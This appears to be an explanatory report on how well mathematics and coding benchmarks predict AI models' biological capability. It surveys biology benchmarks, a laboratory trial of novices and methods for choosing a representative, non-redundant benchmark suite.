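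A newer mathematics benchmark avoids the question of who had access to the answers, because nobody had them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI allows one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

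Astra solved two of the 68 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, again reversing their order on Humanity's Last Exam. Two successes are too few to rank the models, because if they were equally good and solved two problems between them, one of them would solve both about half the time.

Astra's three scores, 97.6%, 57.2% and 3%, can't be compared directly because each depends on how hard the test's questions are. They therefore don't show that Astra is better at research mathematics than at expert questions. The two mathematics scores are almost 95 percentage points apart, and a report could label either one "mathematics".

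Comparing two models on the same test is safer, although how much a gap in points means still depends on where the scores fall on the scale. Astra leads by 9.8 points on Tier 4 and trails by 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, but on the logit scale that BenchPress uses, those gaps are 1.7 and 0.3.

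## Why coding benchmarks do not measure biological capability

Coding benchmarks resemble laboratory work more closely than mathematics benchmarks do. In many of them, a model works through a long task with tools and has to find out why some of its attempts fail, much as a biologist does. Whether this makes a coding suite a better substitute for biology tests than a mathematics suite depends on which parts of biology someone cares about.

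The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and one report, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, call it the de facto standard for tests that involve a whole codebase, and note that 46% of its problems come from one project, the web framework Django.

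### Six parts of biological capability

Biological capability includes at least six kinds of work. Five are slightly broader versions of the parts of laboratory help listed earlier, and the sixth is helping a person at the bench. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | Example | Does SWE-bench exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Recall what a particular enzyme does | No |
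| Reading papers and figures | Read a growth rate off a graph | Hardly, since the material is mostly code and text |
| Data and sequence analysis | Find which genes are more active in diseased tissue | Partly, because it requires programming |
| Designing experiments | Choose suitable controls | No |
| Troubleshooting | Explain why a procedure gave no result | Only in so far as it resembles debugging |
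| Helping a person at the bench | Guide a beginner who describes a problem badly | No, since the model works alone |

Coding and biology overlap most clearly in data analysis. Biologists use programs to analyse large datasets, so a model that can't write working code will struggle with this work. But SWE-bench doesn't test the biological part of the work, such as recognising that a difference between two groups of samples comes from how a technician stored them.

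Coding overlaps less with laboratory troubleshooting. A programmer tracing a bug and a biologist investigating a failed experiment both make a guess and check it. But software often produces an error message, and a model can rerun it within seconds, whereas a failed cell culture may show only dead cells, and the next attempt takes days. The biologist also needs to know what usually goes wrong in that procedure, which practice on software such as Django would not teach.

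### LAB-Bench and LABBench2

LAB-Bench, released in 2024, was among the first benchmarks to test practical research skills in biology. Its multiple-choice questions cover finding and reading papers, using databases, working with DNA and protein sequences, and correcting laboratory protocols. Leading models have since scored close to full marks or higher than humans on some parts.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built *LABBench2*, a harder successor to LAB-Bench with 1,912 tasks. Models now have to write their own answers and often find the relevant material themselves. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on the original, depending on the model and the kind of task.

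Each question about a graph comes in three forms, with the graph itself, with the whole paper that contains it, or with neither, so the model has to find the paper first. Scores fall from each form to the next. A model that reads a graph well when given it may still be of little use to a biologist who doesn't know which paper to look in.

Being able to run code helps most with the 400 questions on DNA and protein sequences and the 14 on cloning (joining pieces of DNA). Laurent and colleagues call tools a "great equalizer" here because access to them reduces the differences between models. This fits the overlap in the table above, since much of the work is manipulating long strings of letters. Even so, models did worse at finding or designing short pieces within a longer sequence than at measuring properties of the whole sequence.

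Tools also helped substantially with questions that require finding a research paper, a patent or a clinical trial, where web search matters more than code. But questions that require an exact entry from a specialised biological database remained among the hardest, even for models with both web search and code. Another 150 questions ask why a panel of medical experts excluded a study from a review of the evidence. The model must identify the study's most important shortcoming without a checklist, and a program can't check that judgement by running a test.

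LABBench2 covers much more biology than SWE-bench, but unevenly. About 67% of its tasks concern scientific literature, patents or clinical trials, 22% concern sequences and cloning, and less than 7% concern troubleshooting. A plain average over all the tasks would therefore depend mostly on how well a model finds and reads documents. Laurent and colleagues also say that they don't try to cover all of biological research, and that the benchmark leaves out physical laboratory work, tasks with unclear goals and projects that last for weeks.

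### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, mainly tests troubleshooting. Its questions are about problems with virology protocols, often include images, and test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists VCT among the three public benchmarks that developers use most often in this area.

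In 2025 a leading model scored 43.8% on VCT, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats these figures but warns readers to keep the limits of benchmarks in mind. Newer models have done better. In a pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that an unreleased model outscored every other model it had tested on VCT. When it announced its public dashboard of scores, SecureBio said that leading models had overtaken human experts and were still improving.

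The scoring rule makes such percentages look lower than one might expect. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model must select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones, with no partial credit. If a model judged each of seven statements correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole question right only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time, and random guessing would almost never succeed.

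Reflection AI applied the same rule to the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, another SecureBio benchmark, which has 200 questions on routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It compared 13 openly available models, including its own, Beam, which it built for coding, reasoning and agentic work. Kimi K3 led with 59.3%, and Beam came eighth with 48.5%. SecureBio puts the median expert's score somewhat below 33%.

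Beam's result counts against the idea that a model built for coding must be poor at biology. But Reflection AI also selected scientific material for Beam's training, which may explain some of its score. Beam's exact rank also means little, because with 200 questions each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and five of the models above Beam were less than 4 points ahead.

### BixBench and the overlap with coding

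The original BixBench (2025) gave models short data-analysis tasks in biology. Its latest successor, *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), requires them to carry out the computational part of an entire study. For each of 20 published studies, a model receives the research aim, instructions on the methods and the raw data, which average 67 gigabytes. The model must then reproduce a set of results, such as a table of the genes that are more active under one condition than another.

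A program compares each result with the published one and counts it as correct if the match is close enough to preserve the main biological interpretation. Koch and colleagues set the threshold for this with the help of experts. Each of the 13 models had to reproduce 138 results, and a model's score is the share it got right in each study, averaged across studies.

GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 0.48, just ahead of Kimi K3 (0.47), GLM 5.2 (0.46) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.46). Claude Opus 5 did well on most studies but saved some results in the wrong format, which lowered its score to 0.41. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored lowest, at 0.00. The average attempt took 6.8 hours, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol needs about three minutes for a typical SWE-bench Verified problem.

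Many of the failures are also common among coding agents. In the worst attempts, models often stopped too early, repeated the same failing step, or failed to install the software they needed. Errors in setting up the scientific method were less common in these attempts, because a model has to get fairly far before it can make such errors. Average scores also fell from 0.37 on studies with less than 50 gigabytes of data to 0.10 on those with more than 100. Coding scores are probably more informative about BixBench3 than about any other biology test described here.

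But BixBench3 specifies which methods the model must use. Otherwise, a scientist might choose a different valid method, and the program would mark the result wrong because it differed from the published one. Koch and colleagues therefore had to remove much of the biological judgement to make the scoring reliable. They mention another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, which gives less guidance and requires 3 to 13 linked statistical decisions per problem.

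A model's score also depends heavily on which study it works on. Koch and colleagues compared pairs of models' scores across the 20 studies and found correlations from −0.27 to 0.99. The overall scores of GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 differed by only 0.02, but on a study of gene regulation in fruit flies, GLM 5.2 scored 0.50 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.25. Some of this variation is noise, since most studies have only a handful of results to reproduce, and reproducing one more can change a score by as much as 0.25.

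A biology test that requires programming can also overstate a model's biological ability. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares models with PhD biologists on three tasks that all involve Python. The models' advantage was most consistent in coding, while the biologists were most competitive on the task that demanded biological creativity. A model can therefore outscore biologists on such a test partly because it is a better programmer. This is the first of Messick's two faults, in which a test measures something it should not.

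### Predicting biology scores from coding scores

The best evidence on how closely coding and biology scores are related is indirect, because Epoch AI's correlations did not include a biology category. If the median correlation of 0.68 between categories also held for coding and biology, coding scores would explain about 46% of the variance in biology scores. A correlation of 0.68 is high by most standards, but it would be lower among models of similar strength.

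The correlation with coding scores may well differ between biology tests. Epoch AI also found that correlations between individual benchmarks and its general index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Coding scores should predict results on BixBench3, which consists largely of programming, better than results on a test of judgement about medical evidence. Kimi K3 came first on the molecular biology test and second on BixBench3, which is consistent with a strong general factor, but one model is weak evidence for it.

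Even a much higher correlation would not make a coding benchmark a measure of biological capability, as experiments on removing knowledge from models show. Researchers use WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a trained model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a method that lowered a model's WMDP score while largely preserving its general capabilities.

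A formula that accurately predicted biology scores from coding scores for every ordinary model would still fail if a developer selectively removed a model's biological knowledge. The model's coding score would be nearly unchanged, so the formula would give nearly the same prediction, and only a biology test would show the loss. The formula would fail in the same way if a developer added biological knowledge, as in the earlier example of a model trained on laboratory data.

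Even on a biology test, a low score doesn't always show that a model lacks the capability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that a lower WMDP score doesn't prove that a hazardous ability is completely gone. Some models also refuse to answer questions on sensitive biology, and Reflection AI's scoring for VCT treats a refusal as a wrong answer, so a low score can reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested both the version intended for release and a "railfree" version, from which OpenAI had removed the restraints that lead to refusals. Coding scores would not help distinguish refusals from a lack of knowledge, because coding tests seldom give a model a reason to refuse.

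### Biology questions and work at the bench

Biology benchmarks can also be poor substitutes for one another. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) divides a benchmark of questions about biological images into four components. Across 18 models, the correlations between components ranged from 0.43 to 0.93 and averaged 0.66. This average is close to the median correlation of 0.68 between entire categories in Epoch AI's data, although the two studies used different models. A model's rank changed by 5.5 places on average between components. Three models were in the top five on every component, so the benchmark identified the strongest models reliably but did not rank the middle of the field reliably.

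None of these tests measures the last part in the table, helping a person at the bench. A model might answer a virology question correctly when an expert describes the problem in technical terms, but be unable to help a beginner who doesn't know which details matter. To test this kind of help, researchers have to put people in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they worked on a series of practical tasks without human guidance, in 39 sessions of four hours. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their scores on VCT and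 on LAB-Bench's questions about protocols and cloning.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.759), nor was the difference on any single task.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the easiest core task, growing cells in culture, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (*p* = 0.059).

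After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate handicap and a large benefit. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, they found that 21 of the steps were each completed by a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group, so the models probably helped people to get started and to get further.

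*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a much larger improvement, 4.16-fold, from tests in which novices worked on a computer instead of in a laboratory. The two studies measured different outcomes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 4.16 is well above the upper end of the trial's interval. An analyst who had relied on the computer-based result would probably have expected far more successes in the laboratory.

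The participants' behaviour suggests reasons for the gap. In the cloning task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and the beginners could not easily spot the errors. Although a model can use a photograph to identify what has gone wrong, 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more were not detectably more successful at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe in words.

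The trial measures what a model and a beginner achieve together, so either could be the cause of a poor result. It used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's experience with them have changed since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still describes the gap between computational ability and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

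### Coding benchmarks that miss other coding tasks

Coding suites can have the same weakness within their own subject. Shibaev and colleagues tested seven openly available models that other teams had tuned to repair software in the style of SWE-bench. They used Django code because so much of SWE-bench Verified comes from it. If tuning had made the models better programmers in general, their scores on other Django tasks should have been among the first to rise.

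They devised three such tasks. In method generation, the model writes a missing function from a description. In method completion, it writes the second half of a function. In program repair, it receives a file with one damaged function and the resulting error report, and must find and fix the function. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. The table gives the SWE-bench Verified score before and after tuning, then the change in points on the other tests.

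| Tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | 7.0, 37.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | 7.0, 38.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 7.0, 40.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 7.0, 34.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | 1.8, 19.0 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
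| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 1.8, 15.2 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 23.0, 42.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven models gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of their 28 scores on four other tests fell. Four of the models got worse on most of those tests. (The paper's text says five, but its table shows four.) The losses in program repair are the most surprising because it is the closest of the four to what SWE-bench tests, yet six of the seven models got worse at it.

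Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the improvements do not transfer to other tasks. This is slightly too strong for method generation, where six of the seven models improved, but those gains were small. With 359 test problems, 2.5 points is about nine functions, and each model had only one attempt.

Some of the losses probably have little to do with programming skill. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B sometimes failed to follow the instructions for the answer. The tuned models had also learned to work in a loop of opening files, running commands and looking at the results, but the Django tests required a single response. They might have done better on a test with those tools. Skywork-SWE's losses would be harder to explain away, because it mostly kept to the required format and still scored lower on three of the four tests.

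Shibaev and colleagues then tuned two models on each of the three Django tasks. Every tuned model improved by 5.3 to 23.1 points on the task it had trained for, but 13 of the 18 scores on other tests fell. The problem therefore isn't limited to SWE-bench.

Even models without such tuning can change rank between coding benchmarks. Qwen3-32B scored 23.0 on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 7.0, but on method completion Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 60.2 and Qwen3-32B scored 43.5. A company that used SWE-bench Verified to choose a model for completing half-written functions would have chosen the wrong one. Shibaev and colleagues regard this as suggestive because it is only one reversal, and they accept that benchmarks separate models of very different strength well enough.

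Models' scores on different kinds of coding task can be only loosely related. *DevBench* (2026) divides coding into six kinds of task and reports the correlations between them for nine models in six programming languages. The correlations range from 0.16, between using software libraries correctly and understanding what a piece of code is for, to 0.74. The average is 0.44, well below Epoch AI's median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. However, nine models is a small sample, and they may have been more alike than those in Epoch AI's data.

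A test can predict a capability poorly even when both involve the same subject. *Before They Can Solve*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, compared ten models before their final training to find which early tests best predicted their later rank on SWE-bench Verified. Ordinary code benchmarks, with short self-contained tasks, did not predict the ranking. Tests built from records of agents working on software problems did much better, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96, even when those problems came from a different benchmark. These tests seem to have done better because they involved the same kind of activity as SWE-bench Verified.

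### Separate thresholds for biology and cyber capability

AI developers don't rely on coding scores to judge biological risk. OpenAI's safety framework assigns a separate capability level for each area of risk, and a "High" level requires extra safeguards. The company first applied that level to biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and to cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. For about seven months, it treated some models as High in biology but none as High in cybersecurity, which is closer to coding. A single score for general or coding ability could not have shown that difference.

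*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of how models respond to biological requests of varying risk, reports that OpenAI treated the later GPT-5.5 as High in both areas. The safeguards differed, with additional cybersecurity protections for finding software vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the model did reach a lower alert threshold, and the company added safeguards as a precaution.

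Reflection AI likewise rated Beam separately for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. All four ratings were "Limited", which means that Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open models. The company says that the molecular biology test can't show whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a person's experimental work, so it based the biological rating on specialised knowledge tests, tests of refusals and agentic tasks as well.

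The choice of benchmarks also differs by area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to begin with LAB-Bench and the biology part of WMDP for biological threats, and with Cybench and eyeballvul for cyber offence. The paper criticises the developer for not stating what score on any of these tests would trigger safeguards. Such a threshold would be hard to justify because the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the relationship between benchmark scores and laboratory success is still uncertain.

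## How to choose a representative set of benchmarks

Choosing benchmarks requires considering content coverage to determine which domains the suite has to include, and predictive coverage to help decide how many benchmarks each domain needs. Content coverage comes first because a statistical method can only choose among the benchmarks in its pool, and a score matrix contains no information about which abilities a buyer needs.

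### Start with the decision

Suppose a research institute wants to buy one AI model for its biologists, who will use it to analyse sequencing data, plan experiments and work out why procedures failed. Before looking at any benchmark, the institute should write down these tasks, the models it is considering and the smallest difference in score that would change its choice.

The choice of models affects the correlations between benchmarks because of range restriction. If the institute is choosing among four leading models, including GPT-3.5 in the matrix will make a mathematics test seem more informative than it is for that choice.

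Whether predicted scores are precise enough depends on the smallest difference that would affect the decision. If a 5-point advantage in troubleshooting would change the institute's choice, BenchPress's predictions are too imprecise to detect it, and the institute has to run a troubleshooting test. If the institute only wants to cut twenty candidates to five, a few general benchmarks will probably be enough. It may therefore need two suites, a small general one for the shortlist and a biological one for the final choice.

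### List the domains

The institute can start from the six parts of biological capability described earlier, or ask its biologists what work they did last month. Published lists are useful for finding omissions. Some divide the capability space by mental ability, others by field of knowledge or occupation.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the dominant classification of human cognitive abilities. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, memory, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, so a model's total score is a percentage. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) also starts from cognitive theory but uses a different classification.

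The ADeLe team considers Google DeepMind's list better grounded than the ten abilities, but objects that neither has general scales for comparing what a task demands with what a model can do. The team isn't a neutral judge, because its own method has such scales. It also discusses a set of OECD scales, on which experts assign levels to AI systems instead of calculating them from test results, and accepts that this approach is simpler and can be useful to policymakers.

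GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. It leaves out jobs that consist mostly of physical work.

None of these lists would suit the institute without changes. In the list of ten abilities, biology is only a small part of general knowledge, while hearing makes up a tenth of the total. GDPval is closer to what people do at work, but it excludes much of the work done at a laboratory bench. The six parts of biological capability leave out memory, which the cognitive lists include. A model that can't keep track of which samples failed earlier in the week would be a poor laboratory assistant, so the institute should add a row for long projects.

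For a claim about general capability, a list of cognitive abilities is a better starting point than a list of biological tasks, and an occupational list suits a claim about office work.

### Measuring demands with ADeLe

ADeLe, the method that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, measures how much of each ability a question requires. Of its 18 scales, eleven are for abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it, which can make a question harder without requiring more ability. Each scale starts at 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, and currently ends at "5 or above".

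A rubric defines every level and gives examples. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with the consensus of five people, on an index where researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the study uses only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The ability is roughly the level at which the model gets half the questions right. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural sciences was 4.3. This estimate uses only the model's own answers, so it doesn't change when other models are added. The study's main criticism of factor analysis is that its results do depend on which other models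 are included.

The scales can explain why a model gets very different results on tests with the same label. GSM8K and OlymMATH Hard are both tests of mathematical reasoning according to their creators, but one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0, while typical OlymMATH Hard questions require about 4 and sometimes 5. A list of domains should therefore also state their difficulty, since a row labelled "data analysis" could mean reading a bar chart or reanalysing an entire study.

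Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. ADeLe averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the question text reached 0.79 on the omitted tasks.

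These results support the scales, though an AUROC of 0.75 still means that one pair in four is ranked in the wrong order. The results also concern which questions a given model will get right, whereas the institute wants to know which of several models is best. A method could predict a model's correct answers well and still separate similar models poorly.

### Testing what a benchmark claims to measure

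ADeLe's ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions have an average level of at least 2 on that ability's scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the average is below 2 on every scale it is not meant to measure. No benchmark in their collection did well on both criteria. The questions in a civil service examination described as a test of logical reasoning varied mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they required.

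OmniMath, a set of Olympiad problems, makes high demands on knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, yet it fails the sensitivity rule for that scale. This is probably because its problems all demand a similar level of knowledge, so the standard deviation of those levels is below 1. Such a benchmark can't locate a model's ability precisely, but it can still show whether the model reaches that level. The institute might want this if it has a minimum standard in mind.

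ADeLe is too coarse for a claim about biology. Its single scale for knowledge of the natural sciences combines biology with physics, chemistry and astronomy, and its current rubrics don't cover images or robotics. The institute would have to write additional rubrics, which Zhou and colleagues encourage.

A predictive model can learn the importance of a dimension only from questions that require it. This limits the ADeLe team's suggestion that the initial list of dimensions matters little if researchers build predictive models and keep the dimensions that prove relevant. Zhou and colleagues report in their preprint that most of the benchmarks they examined hardly required social cognition or spatial reasoning. A researcher who relied on those benchmarks might drop both dimensions, even though a person at the bench needs a model that can guess what a confused beginner means.

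### Find the empty cells

The institute can now make a table with one row for each domain and one column for each candidate benchmark, and count the questions in each cell. Reading tens of thousands of questions would take too long, but a search tool such as BenchBrowser can look for relevant ones in about five seconds per search. It rewrites a request as three sample questions in different formats, finds similar questions among 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and uses a language model to remove those that are off topic.

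Diddee and colleagues used it to compare closely related requests. When they searched for tasks that involved writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were fully relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. For creative writing, the share was 76% for fantasy stories and 52% for historical fiction. These are shares of the search results, not of all existing questions, but a low share suggests that the tool quickly ran out of suitable questions.

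The language model that judges relevance can score results too high. Ten specialists in language technology checked results for 71 requests. On requests that matched an existing specialised benchmark, their average relevance score was 0.58 out of 1, while the language model's was 0.88. The averages were much closer for broad topics (0.96 and 0.92). The institute should therefore have a biologist read a sample from every cell that looks full.

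Two tests in the same cell may also disagree. Diddee and colleagues found that models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on related questions that asked them to complete a text and were scored differently. When this happens, the institute should keep the test closer to how its biologists will use the model, or keep both if it can't tell which is closer.

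Normalised entropy condenses the counts into a single number. If a share *pᵢ* of the questions falls in domain *i*, and the list has *N* domains, then

normalised entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p_N* log *p_N*) / log *N*

An empty domain contributes zero to the sum. The result is 1 when every domain has the same number of questions and 0 when one domain has them all. Here are four invented suites of 100 questions each:

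| Mathematics | Coding | Biology | Law | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The suite with no law questions has higher entropy than the one that covers all four domains unevenly. Entropy measures evenness, so a suite can score high despite an empty cell, and the institute should always check the counts too.

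*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to tests of machine learning and finance, using lists of competencies built from textbook chapters. The machine learning questions in MMLU-Pro had a normalised entropy of 0.81 and those in Humanity's Last Exam 0.68, while the paper's own benchmark reached 0.98. In corporate finance, three existing benchmarks scored between 0.60 and 0.84, and the new one scored 0.997.

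The comparison favours the new benchmarks, because Islam and colleagues generated their questions from the same chapters that define the competencies. Humanity's Last Exam is also at a disadvantage because only 21 of its questions were about machine learning, and 21 questions can't spread evenly over more than 21 competencies. But the gaps are real, since both older tests had few or no questions in several areas of machine learning.

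Their method can also fill empty cells. One language model writes a chain of reasoning from the material in a chapter, then a multiple-choice question that requires that reasoning, and a second model checks the result. This produced 1,854 questions for $515. Experts found wrong answers in 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine learning questions and in none of 102 on finance. They spent about 24 minutes on each question, so their time probably cost more than the $515.

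The institute could use this method for factual knowledge or the choice of controls. It would not help with the row for assisting a person at the bench, which requires a laboratory trial. If no suitable test exists and the institute can't run its own trial, it should leave the cell empty and narrow its claim accordingly.

### Remove redundant benchmarks

After this step, some rows may contain more benchmarks than the institute can run. Correlations can help it decide which to drop. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) recommends facility location, a method that Yao and colleagues had already applied to benchmarks. The name comes from the problem of where to open a few warehouses so that every customer is close to one. Here the chosen benchmarks are the warehouses, and all the benchmarks in the pool are the customers.

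Each benchmark in the pool gets credit for its highest correlation with any chosen benchmark, and negative correlations count as zero. A chosen benchmark correlates perfectly with itself, so its own credit is 1. The value of a chosen set *A* is the sum of these credits:

value of *A* = sum over every benchmark *j* of the highest *r_ij* for any *i* in *A*

Trying every possible set takes too long when the pool is large, so a program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the benchmark that raises the value most. This shortcut provably reaches at least 63% of the best possible value, and in practice it comes much closer.

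The method chose five of the 57 subjects in MMLU: professional psychology, a miscellaneous category, elementary mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. Professional psychology was the best stand-in for 27 of the other subjects and the miscellaneous category for 21. MMLU contains several biology subjects, but none of the five is about biology. In MMLU, the five can predict results on subjects whose content they don't cover because models rank so similarly on exam questions in the same format.

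Smola compared facility location with six other ways of choosing benchmarks, on 11 score matrices from public sources. He chose benchmarks using some of the models, then predicted the held-out models' scores on the remaining benchmarks. The table gives results for five chosen benchmarks on his four main matrices, as *R*², the share of the variance in the remaining scores that the predictions explained. An *R*² of zero means the predictions were no better than guessing each benchmark's average, and a negative value means they were worse.

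| Score matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5,452 models and 57 subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Text embedding, 263 models and 56 tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine merged leaderboards, 118 models and 114 benchmarks | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress, 83 models and 49 benchmarks | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

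"Explained variance" chooses the benchmarks that together best predict the whole pool in a regression. "Entropy" repeatedly adds the benchmark that those already chosen predict worst. Across all 11 matrices, facility location was never significantly worse than entropy or random choice, and it was significantly better than each in about half of 32 comparisons. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six comparisons, but by at most 0.005.

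Random selection did surprisingly well. On MMLU, it trailed careful selection by only 0.029 with five subjects but by 0.109 with one, so careful selection matters most when the budget allows very few tests.

On the BenchPress matrix, no method was significantly better than random choice. Too few models had scores on the same tests for Smola to estimate the correlations well. With exact estimates, the explained-variance method would have reached an *R*² of 0.756, but it actually reached −0.085. This result weakens Zeng and Papailiopoulos's conclusion that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than their number, although they used a different prediction method and a larger matrix.

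Selection by correlation works worst on a matrix of scores that developers and papers report for leading models, which are the models the institute is considering. It works best on MMLU, where thousands of openly available models have been scored on every test.

### A worked example with seven benchmarks

Suppose the pool contains three mathematics benchmarks, three coding benchmarks and one biology benchmark. Correlations are 0.9 within mathematics, 0.8 within coding, 0.6 between mathematics and coding, and 0.3 between biology and each of the other benchmarks.

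If the program starts with a mathematics benchmark, that benchmark gets a credit of 1, the other two mathematics benchmarks get 0.9 each, the three coding benchmarks get 0.6 each, and biology gets 0.3. The total is 1 + 1.8 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 4.9. The total is 4.7 for a coding benchmark and 2.8 for biology, so the program picks a mathematics benchmark first.

Adding a coding benchmark next raises its own credit from 0.6 to 1 and that of each of the other two coding benchmarks from 0.6 to 0.8, a total gain of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. Adding the biology benchmark instead raises only its own credit, from 0.3 to 1, a gain of 0.7, so the coding benchmark is chosen second.

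| Candidate | Value as first choice | Gain as second choice | Gain as second choice if domains have equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Coding | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Biology | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The method handles redundancy well, since another mathematics benchmark would add only 0.1. But an institute with a budget for two tests would get mathematics and coding and learn little about biology.

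The last column gives each domain the same total weight, so each mathematics or coding benchmark has a weight of one third and the biology benchmark has a weight of one. Only the weights have changed, and mathematics still comes first, but biology now comes second by a wide margin.

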